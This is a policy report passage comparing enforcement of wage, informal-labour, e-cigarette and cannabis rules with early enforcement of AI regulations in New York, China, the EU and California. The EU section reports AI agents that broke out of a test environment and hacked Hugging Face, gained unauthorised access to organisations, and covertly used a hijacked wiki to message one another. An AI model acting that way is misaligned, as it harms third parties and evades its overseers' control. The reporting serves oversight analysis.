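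Public enforcement and class actions together recovered nearly $1 billion for workers in 2025, according to *Nearly $1 billion in stolen wages was recovered for workers in 2025* by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for low-paid workers. Rutgers University's *Labor investigator staffing hits 52-year low, raising the risk of wage theft* (2025) puts workers' annual losses from minimum-wage violations alone at more than $13 billion. Workers therefore recovered at most about 8 cents of each dollar lost, and probably less, because the $1 billion also includes unpaid overtime and other kinds of underpayment.

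In May 2025 the Wage and Hour Division had 611 investigators, the fewest since at least 1973. Rutgers University calculates that this is one for every 278,000 workers and every 20,000 workplaces. To visit each workplace once a year, each investigator would have to inspect about 80 every working day. The number of investigators peaked at 1,232 in 1978 and was still 1,067 in 2012, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Number of federal wage and hour investigators is at a historic low*. It may have fallen further since May 2025. The Department of Labor expects the division's main budget to pay for 1,016 staff of all kinds in the 2027 fiscal year, compared with 1,128 in 2025.

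British employers are more likely to be caught. HMRC caught 1,456 underpaying firms in the year to March 2019. Stansbury estimates that between 10,960 and 94,490 firms were underpaying, which puts the chance of being caught at 1.5% to 13%. The range is wide because the Low Pay Commission estimates how many workers are underpaid, but not how many firms employ them.

Stansbury suggests that Britain does better because it has more inspectors for each covered worker, with one for every 4,468 compared with one for every 175,000 in the United States in 2018. But these ratios have the same problem as the prevalence figures, since the British one counts only workers near the minimum. Measured against all employees, Britain had about one inspector for every 63,000, nearly three times the American rate rather than forty times.

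### Why workers seldom complain

Around half of the division's investigations start with a worker's complaint. But David Weil, who later headed the division, and Amanda Pyles estimated that it receives only one complaint for every 130 overtime violations. They also found that the industries with the most complaints were not the ones with the most violations. A regulator that only responds to complaints will therefore often send its inspectors to industries with fewer violations.

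Some workers don't know that their pay is illegal, and others can't prove it. Many fear retaliation. In Bernhardt's survey, 43% of the workers who had complained to their employer or tried to form a union said they had suffered it. In industries where people change jobs often, leaving may be easier than complaining.

British workers rarely complain either. They must contact Acas, the public advisory service for workplace disputes, before taking an employer to a tribunal. Acas received 10,310 calls about the minimum wage in the year to March 2018, at most one for every 43 underpaid workers. The next year, workers took 350 minimum-wage cases to a tribunal.

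Workers who win a wage claim may still not get their money. Between 2010 and 2020, Texas ordered employers to pay nearly $99 million in unpaid wages, but according to Galvin and colleagues, workers had not received 80% of it by 2022. An employer who ignores such an order and faces no further action pays nothing for the violation.

### What happens when the minimum rises

Clemens and Strain studied 2011 to 2018, when some states raised their minimum wage by more than $3 and others kept the federal rate of $7.25 an hour. They compared changes in underpayment between states that raised the minimum and states that did not, so that anything affecting all states equally would cancel out.

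Among untipped hourly workers aged 16 to 25, each $1 increase in the minimum wage raised average pay by 27 cents. The average rose by much less than a dollar because many of these workers already earned more than the new minimum. Average underpayment rose by 3.8 cents, or 14% of the wage gain. That share was 19% for workers aged 16 to 35 and 22% for those aged 16 to 65. If employers were legally required to pay the whole gain, they paid 82% to 88% of what the increase required, depending on the age group.

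The deterrence condition does not depend on how much an employer underpays, so it doesn't obviously predict that more employers will underpay when the minimum rises. But a higher minimum can give employers who paid more than the old one a reason to break the law that they didn't have before.

Clemens and Strain add that some workers lose their reason to complain. Suppose a worker's output is worth $10 an hour to the firm and the minimum rises to $12. If she reports her employer, the firm has to pay her more than her work is worth and will probably let her go, so both are better off if she doesn't.

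This may also explain why underpayment increased more in states with stricter enforcement laws when the minimum rose, even though those states had less underpayment to begin with. Under weak enforcement, many of the employers who began underpaying after the increase would already have been doing so. The evidence for the larger increase in stricter states is weaker when Clemens and Strain measure the amount of underpayment instead of the number of workers affected.

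Underpayment did not increase in states where the minimum rises automatically with inflation. Clemens and Strain think this is because employers can plan for small, predictable increases. The result also makes survey errors an unlikely explanation for their findings, since people should remember their wages no better in these states than elsewhere. If anything, they should remember them less well, because a minimum linked to inflation is usually an odd amount.

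### Strong laws and active inspectors

Galvin and colleagues also studied whether enforcement makes a difference. They scored each state's laws by the powers and penalties they provide, then asked state labour departments how they enforce those laws in practice. Of the 46 departments, 42 replied. Departments scored higher if they inspected without waiting for a complaint, checked whole companies instead of a single worker's pay, put the most serious complaints first, investigated retaliation and imposed large penalties.

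Many departments don't use the powers they have. Of those that replied, 24 are legally allowed to inspect without a complaint, but only ten do so regularly. Of the 27 allowed to investigate retaliation, seven do.

States with stronger laws did not have less underpayment, and states with more active departments had only slightly less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in states with strong laws, the predicted chance that a worker is underpaid was 5.6% if the department did very little and 3.4% if it did everything on the list. There was no such difference for tipped workers or for those not paid by the hour, who are among the most vulnerable.

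The study by Galvin and colleagues gives only weak support for the conclusion in *The Enforcement Gap* (2026), the Institute for Policy Research's summary of it, that the use of authority matters more than the number of "cops on the beat". The study found no clear relationship between the number of investigators and violations, but Galvin and colleagues call their measure of investigator numbers crude. Active enforcement also takes staff. When Missouri cut its wage investigators from fourteen to two, it could no longer carry out inspections on its own initiative.

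It is also uncertain whether the fall from 5.6% to 3.4% is causal, and Galvin and colleagues say their method cannot show this. They compared states over the same three years and did not track how underpayment changed when a state's enforcement changed. States with active departments may differ in other ways that also reduce underpayment. The researchers adjusted for many of these differences, including unemployment, house prices, union membership and the governor's party, but could not adjust for all of them. Causation may also run the other way, if states adopt strong laws because underpayment is common there.

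One of the study's own checks suggests that the size of the effect is unreliable. The check used only six states with fairly strong laws and projected the result to slightly stronger laws. The predicted chance of underpayment fell from 38% to 0.4% as enforcement became more active, a drop that is hard to believe when the national rate is 3.3%.

Ohio offers better evidence of cause, although it is only one state. In 2006 its voters approved a constitutional amendment that made employers pay triple damages for underpayment, and violations fell sharply. In 2008 the governor told state agencies to waive penalties for first-time offenders. The law and the number of investigators stayed the same, but violations soon returned to their earlier level. The recession under way by then could also have contributed.

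### Why most employers still comply

Many employers obey minimum-wage laws, even though the deterrence condition implies that hardly any who could save money by underpaying would comply. Nearly four in five British workers close to the minimum receive it, at least according to employers, and 60% of the fast-food outlets inspected at random had no violations.

Many employers have nothing to gain by breaking minimum-wage laws. In 2022, only 1.3% of American workers paid by the hour earned the federal minimum or less, because most employers have to offer more than that to attract staff. This helps to explain why only 3.3% of all workers are underpaid. Few AI rules require only what companies would do anyway. A company might test its product for bias because its customers expect it to, but it probably wouldn't file a registration form unless the law required it. The underpayment rates among low-wage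 workers (17%) and British workers near the minimum (22%) are therefore better guides to compliance with AI rules than the 3.3% rate.

Lawsuits probably deter large American employers more than inspectors do. Workers filed an average of 7,900 federal wage cases a year between 2013 and 2019, and a firm that loses one pays about $4 for each dollar it underpaid. Large firms also have more employees, any of whom might complain, and more to lose from bad publicity. Small firms have less to fear from the courts, because a claim for a few workers is often too small to interest a lawyer. An estimated 23% of workers have also signed away their right to join a class action.

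Finally, many people would rather obey the law, even when breaking it would pay. Clemens and Strain model this by assuming that managers lose something personally when they break the law. Nobody has measured how many employers comply for this reason, and Stansbury calls for research on it. States that link their minimum wage to inflation provide some indirect evidence. Employers there mostly paid the small, predictable increases, although there is no sign that inspectors visited them more often than employers elsewhere.

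## What do informal markets show about rules that small sellers can ignore?

Wage inspectors can visit only the workplaces they know about, and they may not know about a seller who never registers. An informal market is trade in lawful kinds of goods or work that takes place outside registration, licensing or tax. According to *Heterogeneous returns of informality* (Otero-Cortés, 2022), about 35% of employees in Brazil work informally. AI services offered without a required filing would form the same kind of market, and some of the best evidence on what inspectors can do about one comes from Brazil.

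### Two margins

*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) separates two decisions, which economists call margins. The extensive margin is whether a firm registers at all, and a street workshop with no tax number is informal in this sense. The intensive margin is how many workers a registered firm hires off the books, as when a factory declares only 40 of its 50 workers. Brazilian firms with more than 500 employees hire about 10% of their workers informally, according to the Inter-American Development Bank.

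An AI provider could evade registration in either way. A programmer might build a chatbot on another company's model, sell subscriptions and never make the required filing. Or a company might register its main chatbot but leave out a companion app. An enforcer would have to look outside the register to find the programmer. It would already know the company's name, but would need access to the company's list of products to find the missing app.

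Firms' decisions to register and to hire workers informally affect each other. In Ulyssea's model, which uses Brazilian data, cheaper registration leads more firms to register. But according to Otero-Cortés's summary, the newly registered firms hire many informal workers, so the amount of informal work hardly changes. Stricter labour inspection reduces informal work but makes registering less attractive, so more firms stay unregistered. An AI regulator that audits registered companies closely and seldom looks for unregistered ones would create the same incentive not to register.

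Hiring one worker off the books in Brazil is profitable for much the same reason as underpaying one in the United States, because the expected penalty is smaller than the savings. At the 2015 minimum wage of 788 reais a month, an urban employer owed 20% of the wage in social insurance, or about 1,890 reais a year. Otero-Cortés puts the fine for an unregistered worker at about 400 reais. Even if the employer also had to repay the whole year's contributions, complying would be cheaper only if the detection probability exceeded 82%, and inspectors visit about 5% of registered establishments a year. The fine doubles with each further infraction, so hiring dozens of workers off the books is riskier than hiring one.

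### What inspections change

*Informality* (Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to get informal firms to register. Explaining the procedure or refunding the fee had little effect in most studies. In one experiment, firms registered in large numbers only when researchers also paid them the equivalent of two months' profit. Inspections worked better. In the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, researchers randomly chose which firms municipal inspectors would visit, and a visit raised the chance of registering by 21 to 27 percentage points. The visits did not lead neighbouring firms to register, so inspectors would have had to visit those firms too.

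Ulyssea (2018) estimates that only 9.3% of Brazil's informal firms were productive businesses kept out of the formal sector by entry costs. Another 41.9% could have survived as registered firms but earned more by staying informal. The remaining 48.8% were too unproductive ever to register, so enforcement could only close them. If small AI sellers resemble these firms, few of them will register just because filing is free and online.

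Almeida and Carneiro (2012), in *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and Informality*, measured how inspections affect a whole town's labour market. Labour offices may send inspectors where violations are common, so simply comparing towns with many and few inspections could mislead. They instead used distance from the local offices where Brazilian inspectors are based, because distant firms get fewer visits. Remote towns differ in other ways too, but distance should reduce inspections less in states with more inspectors per firm. They therefore tested whether the labour-market gap between remote towns and towns near an office was different in well-staffed states. This removes any effect of remoteness that is the same in every state.

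In Brazil, more inspection was associated with more formal employment, less self-employment (which is mostly informal there) and more people without jobs. The share of people in informal wage jobs did not measurably change. Almeida and Carneiro explain that inspections made employers provide benefits that workers value, such as severance pay. Employers recovered the cost by paying lower wages, except near the minimum wage, where they could not. As a result, low-paid formal jobs became more attractive to workers, but employers had a reason to offer fewer of them.

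The evidence has two weaknesses. The job data come from the 2000 census and the inspection data from 2002, so the method assumes that the pattern of inspections was stable between those years. The effects on self-employment and joblessness also appear only after the analysis adjusts for other differences between states, such as income. However, Almeida and Carneiro checked that their measure did not also predict a town's income, industries or quality of government.

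*When the Inspector Knocks at the Door* (Lira, Freguglia and colleagues, 2026) links 1.3 million Brazilian workplace inspections from 2007 to 2017 to records of formal employment, and studies workplaces that inspectors visited only once. Employers cannot predict when an inspector will come, which makes it possible to compare workplaces already visited with those visited later.

Employment at inspected workplaces fell by 7.8% within three years, mainly because hiring dropped by 9.5%. Even workplaces that received no penalty shrank, probably because the inspection made their owners expect another. Workplaces fined for informality grew slightly, largely by registering people who already worked there. The records cover only formal contracts, so a firm that moved staff off the books after an inspection would also seem to have shrunk.

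*Increasing the Cost of Informal Employment* (Samaniego de la Parra and Fernández Bujanda, 2024) found a similar pattern in Mexico, using more than 480,000 inspections of workplaces that the government chose at random. Inspected firms registered some of their informal workers, but others lost their jobs, and formal employment was 11% lower a year after the first inspection. Small AI providers might also respond to an inspection by withdrawing a product, which would be good if the product was dangerous but a loss if it was harmless and only missing a form.

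### E-cigarettes: an illegal product on open sale

Informal workers are hard to see, but illegal e-cigarettes are sold openly in American shops. A 2009 law requires companies to get authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before marketing a new tobacco product. The Government Accountability Office's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026) reports that more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette are on sale, of which the FDA has authorized 39.

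The latest estimate of the market share of unauthorised e-cigarettes comes from Schoute, Kittle and colleagues (2026), in *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025*. They matched products in four weeks of checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets and other chains against the FDA's list of authorised products by brand, model, flavour, nicotine strength and volume. Unauthorised products made up 69.4% of sales by value.

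| Flavour | Share of all e-cigarette sales | Share of that flavour's sales with authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 20.8% | 93.1% |
| Menthol | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| Fruit, sweet, mint and others | 38.8% | 0% |
| Unknown or not applicable | 1.9% | 61.5% |

Manufacturers may change a product's label without telling the public, so Schoute and colleagues also counted near matches as authorised. Without those near matches, the unauthorised share would be 77.5%. The data leave out vape shops and online sellers, where the share may be higher. Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products* put the share at 86% in 2024, but it used a different data supplier and matching method, so the share may not have fallen by that much.

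The FDA has authorised no fruit or sweet flavours, so customers who want them can buy only illegal products. These flavours make up more than half of all unauthorised sales. Smokers who want a tobacco flavour nearly always buy a legal product. Menthol is harder to explain, because legal versions exist but make up only about a quarter of menthol sales.

New products also appear quickly. NAQC's *New E-cigarette Sales Data from CDC Foundation's Monitoring Tobacco Project* (2026) reports that Americans bought 6,957 different e-cigarette products in the six months to March 2026. But small, short-lived sellers are only part of the problem. Just 117 unauthorised refill products made up about 28% of all e-cigarette sales, while 4,186 unauthorised disposables made up about 41%. The FDA could easily list those 117 products from checkout data, so the weakness must lie in what happens after they are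 identified.

*Solving the Illicit Nicotine Problem*, from the convenience stores' trade association NACS, says that shops that obey the law lose customers, who go elsewhere for illegal vapes and do the rest of their shopping there too. It gives no figure for the loss, and NACS has an interest in tougher enforcement against its members' rivals. NACS also says that shops lack the information to tell legal products from illegal ones, and Schoute and colleagues agree that the public data are inadequate.

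### Cannabis after legalisation

Canada legalised recreational cannabis in 2018, and licensed shops in California began selling it the same year. Most Canadian buyers have since moved to legal sellers, while most of the cannabis that Californians consume still comes from unlicensed ones.

Hammond, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions to legal cannabis markets*, estimated the number of Canadian users from a national health survey and asked 5,656 of them what they spent and where. In the year to September 2022, 78% of spending went to legal sellers and 22%, or $1.49 billion, to illegal ones. Their estimate of legal spending was within two percentage points of the government's sales records. The estimate of illegal spending has no such check, and some people may have understated what they spent.

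Later surveys give similar results. Canadians reported getting 78% of their cannabis from legal sources, according to Business of Cannabis' *Overwhelming Majority (80%) of Canadian Cannabis Now Sourced from Legal Distributors*. The news site Marijuana Moment reports that in a 2024 government survey, 72% of users said they usually bought from legal shops or websites, up from 37% in 2019.

Californians consume about 3.8 million pounds of cannabis a year, of which 2.4 million, or 63%, is unlicensed, according to state regulator figures cited in Highly Capitalized's *California Cannabis Delivered Steady Tax Dollars in Q1 2026*. The total is an estimate because nobody records illegal sales. If actual consumption were a fifth lower and licensed sales were unchanged, the unlicensed share would still be 54%.

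California's illegal growers also supply other states. They produced about 11.4 million pounds in 2024, compared with 1.4 million from licensed growers, according to MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* (2025). Authorities seized a record 377,010 pounds in 2025, according to MJBizDaily's *California reports record illicit cannabis seizures as cultivation tax cut* (2026). That equals about 3% of the 2024 illegal crop, so for growers who escape prosecution, the seizures work roughly like a 3% tax.

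Licensed cannabis sellers in California pay far more than unlicensed ones. Licensed shops paid $261.7 million in excise and sales tax in the second quarter of 2026, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). If sales were running at their 2025 rate, that was a little over 25% of the shops' revenue. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market Outlook Executive Summary* (2025) reports that fees and other compliance costs make licensed cannabis expensive to produce, while licensed growers must compete with unlicensed ones.

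Licensed cannabis sales in California fell from $4.4 billion in 2023 to $4.2 billion in 2024 and $3.9 billion in 2025, according to MJBizDaily's *California cannabis sales dip slightly again in first quarter of 2026* (2026). Sales and prices were already falling before the temporary tax rise in 2025 that many in the industry blame, though the tax may have made the decline worse.

High taxes cannot be the whole explanation, because Canadian governments earn 45 cents of each dollar spent on legal cannabis, according to Statistics Canada's *Alcohol and cannabis sales in Canada, April 2024 to March 2025*. That figure includes the profits of government-owned sellers, so it is not directly comparable with California's taxes, but it gives little reason to think that Canada won buyers over with low taxes. Canada also legalised cannabis nationwide at once, whereas California's illegal growers still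 have customers in other states. This demand probably helps keep them in business and their product available in California.

### When an informal market stays large

These cases suggest four conditions that help an informal market to stay large, each of which researchers could test.

| Condition | How to test it | AI apps for consumers | AI sold to large organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry is cheap | Count how soon new sellers replace those removed | Holds | Holds for building a product, less for selling it |
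| Buyers do not care whether a seller is legal | See whether buyers ask for proof, or pay more for it | Probably holds | Probably fails |
| The rule makes legal products dearer or less attractive | Compare prices and features | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Sellers share no common supplier | Find how many depend on the same few firms | Holds for sellers running open models themselves | Same |

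Low entry costs alone don't sustain an illegal market. Canadians can still buy from illegal dealers, but most choose not to. Buyers can keep such a market going even if they don't dislike the law, as long as they want something that legal sellers don't offer or can find it cheaper elsewhere.

The evidence on common suppliers comes mostly from research on Brazilian taxes. Under a value-added tax, a firm can deduct the tax its suppliers have paid, but purchases from informal suppliers earn no deduction. Registered firms therefore prefer to buy from other registered firms. Ulyssea and colleagues report that a Brazilian firm is more likely to be formal when its suppliers and customers are formal, and when they face stricter tax enforcement.

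### How far AI services fit

Starting an AI service is cheaper than starting a cannabis farm. A programmer needs either a subscription to someone else's model or a downloaded model and a rented computer. If regulators close the service, its owner can reopen it under another name. Sellers of the unregistered services that Chinese regulators look for can do the same. Deleting one copy of a program also leaves the other copies intact, whereas police can burn a cannabis crop they seize.

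Free copying also lets one seller serve the whole market, which tends to concentrate users in a few services. If compliance costs €50,000 a year, a service with 100 customers pays €500 per customer, while one with a million pays 5 cents. The small service has a much stronger reason to ignore the rule, but it has few users. The number of sellers who break a rule may therefore be a poor guide to how many people they reach. This is already true to a lesser degree of e-cigarettes, where unauthorised products make up 97% of the barcodes on sale but 69% of sales. The gap could be much wider among AI services, because most people use a handful of well-known chatbots.

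Consumers are unlikely to check whether a chatbot's maker has filed the right form, and most could not tell from using the chatbot. A bank or hospital buying AI has lawyers and insurers, and its contract can require proof of compliance. It may also be liable, as employers are under New York City's hiring law. Large buyers could spread compliance to their suppliers, as registered firms do under Brazil's tax. This works only if the buyers fear enforcement themselves, and a small employer may be no more careful than the seller.

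Sellers who rent access to the same AI model share a supplier, as do sellers who depend on the same app store. The app store could refuse apps that lack a registration number. Brazil's workshops and California's growers mostly have no such supplier. A seller who runs an open model on its own computer doesn't need the model's maker either, but it still has to reach its customers.

The price gap depends on what the rule demands. Telling users that they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing and barely makes the product less appealing, so a seller gains little by leaving the notice out. A full risk assessment for a hiring tool costs more. A ban creates the widest gap, because legal sellers cannot offer the product at all. Buyers of a banned app that undresses people in photographs have no legal alternative, like buyers of banned fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes. A registration scheme for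 law-abiding developers won't reach the people who sell such an app.

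## How well are AI rules being enforced and obeyed so far?

Few AI rules have been in force long enough to provide much evidence of how well they are enforced or obeyed. The best-documented case is New York City's hiring law, because researchers and state auditors both independently checked employers' compliance.

### New York City's hiring law

About five months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported on 391 employers that 155 students had checked while acting as job seekers. The students found published bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices telling candidates about scoring software from 13 (3%).

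The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether the law covers these employers. The law covers a scoring program only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a manager's. So two firms can buy the same program and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and there is no formal way to challenge that decision.

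The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If it covered 5% of the 391 employers, or about 20 firms, the 18 audits would imply a compliance rate of about 90%. If it covered 20%, the rate would be 23%, and if it covered half, 9%. Surveys suggest that hiring software is widespread, which makes the 5% figure unlikely, but they don't measure how much weight employers give to the software's scores.

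Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing. Some involve no breach, since the employer may not use such software or may send its notices by email. Others are clear breaches, as when an employer has never heard of the law, or commissioned an audit but kept the results private. An employer may also have concluded that its software falls outside the law. That could be correct or an honest mistake. It could also be avoidance, if the firm reduced the weight of the score to escape the audit, or evasion, if it only claims to have done so.

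Employers have a good reason to keep poor audit results private. The audits report impact ratios, which are the share of one group's applicants that the software selects, divided by the share for the group it selects most often. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would comply by publishing it, but would also give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because vendors adjust their software to stay above 0.8 or because employers with lower ratios don't publish, and the published audits are consistent with either explanation.

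New York City relies on complaints to find violations of Local Law 144, its law on automated hiring tools. The New York State Comptroller audited how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection received only two complaints in those two years. The auditors also made twelve test calls about hiring software, and the city routed only three correctly. If real calls were routed correctly at the same rate, about eight people may have tried to complain, but twelve calls are too few for more than a rough estimate.

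DCWP reviewed 32 firms and found one problem, while state auditors reviewed the same firms and found at least 17. The city's reviewers missed most of these problems even though publication duties should be easy to enforce. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

These figures give a rough estimate of the odds of getting caught. Thirty-two reviews in two years is 16 a year, so if 1,000 employers were breaking the law (an invented number), each would have a 1.6% chance of a review in a given year. If DCWP then recognised one violation in 17, the chance of being caught would be about 0.1%. Even if the city demanded the maximum of $546,500 for a full year of unaudited use, the expected fine would be only about $500 a year, which is almost certainly less than a bias audit costs. With 100 violators, the expected fine would be about $5,000, which might deter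 some employers.

This record may improve. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and DLA Piper advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. The students' checks date from the law's first months, when auditing hiring software was a new industry and some employers were probably still looking for an auditor. But handling calls properly would not solve the problem of null compliance, because the city would still need a way to find out which employers use the software. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively or demand documents.

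### China's filings and campaigns

China's regulator reports much larger numbers. The Cyberspace Administration said that 346 generative AI services had completed their filings by the end of March 2025, and the total has grown since. Between April and June 2025, it took action against about 3,500 AI products in a campaign against AI misuse. In the first phase of its 2026 campaign, it took action against more than 14,000.

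The campaign totals combine several kinds of breach, so comparing the 3,500 with the 346 does not show that ten products evade the rule for each one that obeys it. Some products lacked a filing, while others cloned people's voices without consent or undressed people in photographs. A service with a valid filing could still be counted because of what it produced. Officials also counted small apps that run inside larger ones, and one developer may offer many of these.

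The count of 346 filings is also an incomplete measure of compliance, because an app built on another company's filed model can usually go through a simpler local registration instead.

The increase from 3,500 to 14,000 is equally hard to interpret. There were more AI products in 2026, so the same rate of non-compliance would have produced more cases. Officials may also have searched harder or counted more kinds of breach. Checking a random sample of the AI services in Chinese app stores against the register would resolve this uncertainty, as random inspections did for American fast-food outlets, but the administration does not appear to have published such a check.

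The totals still show that at least thousands of products, and possibly thousands of sellers, broke some AI rule in a country whose regulator can order app stores and platforms to remove them. They also show that a regulator can act against large numbers of small products when platforms do much of the removing. It is unknown how many of the sellers came back under another name, so it is difficult to say whether the campaigns reduced the number of unlawful products for long.

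### The EU's AI Office

The EU began enforcement with a small staff, which was a problem. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced models employed 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. That unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

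Other published figures differ, mostly because they cover different groups. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the European Parliament before August that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, wrote of 38 additional people, which may refer to the posts the Commission was still advertising. By late September, the safety unit still had only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* count cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

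Five members of the European Parliament had warned in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is more than double the 71 people in the two units. National authorities were further behind. In March 2026, most countries were still missing from the Commission's list of contact points.

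For the first year, the companies had duties but the AI Office could not penalise them. The European Commission says the office used this time to receive information from providers and hold technical discussions with them on reducing risks. The Next Web reports, however, that the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Virkkunen said companies would have to grant such access from August if the office needed it.

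The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Providers of the most capable models, which carry extra duties, got additional questions.

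A request for information is a modest step, but the Commission can fine a provider that answers incompletely, up to the same maximum as for breaking the main rules. A company that would rather not describe its security practices therefore risks as large a fine for leaving something out as for having poor security. This matters because the office can't inspect most of what happens inside a frontier developer and must rely largely on written answers.

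By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

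In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The office does not appear to have fined anyone or ordered a company to change a model by then.

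A regulator needs evidence before it can penalise anyone, so four months without a fine is not a sign of failure. Still, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Civil society critics of the European Commission want the office to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

### Who noticed the incidents first

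Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained of the Hugging Face attack that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". That may well be true of members of parliament, but officials at the Commission, which enforces the rules, told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before the incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

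The enforcers nevertheless depended on OpenAI, which had not noticed the attack either. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

In another case, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and has filed a report with the Commission, which has not disclosed when the report arrived. The date matters because the incident took place in the spring, and the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". According to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the company commented publicly.

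It is unclear whether any reporting deadline applied. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But the agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm. Neither category covers a model that behaves in ways its developer never intended but damages nothing.

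The Hugging Face attack exposed a problem that hiring more staff may not solve. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released. For this reason, Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The lawyers Constantin cites also doubt that the Act covers such testing. The Commission can still ask how a company tests and contains its models, but it may have no power to penalise the company for what it learns.

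In an open letter to European leaders, several campaign groups and researchers called for the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The wiki case suggests that verification would have to cover what companies failed to notice as well as what they chose not to report.

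### Marks on AI-generated content

The AI Act's new transparency rules require the makers of AI generators to add machine-readable marks to the output, so that software can recognise an image or recording as artificial. Separately, anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must label it visibly.

The best available measurement was made before either duty applied. In *Missing the Mark* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 18%. The generators that fell short were not breaking the law at the time. The figures show how much marking and labelling companies did voluntarily, and therefore how many had to change something to comply.

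Compliance with marking rules is easier to measure than compliance with New York City's bias audit rule. A researcher can generate an image and look for the mark, without asking whether the company considers itself covered. She can also calculate a failure rate from a list of popular generators, because nearly every system on it must mark its images. The test can understate compliance, though, because she may miss an invisible watermark that only the company's own software can read.

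The sample also favours well-known systems, whose makers have more to lose from bad publicity. Obscure generators and people who run downloaded models at home may mark their output less often, but they are harder to sample. Most people probably use a few large services, so weighting each generator by the number of images it makes would give a better picture of what people see online.

More than 180 organisations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking when the duties began, according to the European Commission. No published test comparable to the 2025 study has yet checked whether the signatories follow the code. Repeating that study on the same 50 generators would be cheap and would give the AI Act one of its first before-and-after measurements.

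### California's frontier law

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this rating triggered extra protections against the model acting deceptively or escaping its developer's control. OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said it required those protections only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

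Outsiders could make this accusation without an inspection or a leak only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than that a company choose its own safety plan and be honest about it. That makes the law easy to obey. But a company that writes its own rules can make them vague, then argue about their meaning after someone notices a problem.

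A spokesperson for the Attorney General told Fortune that the office was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". The office does not appear to have announced a case over the allegation.

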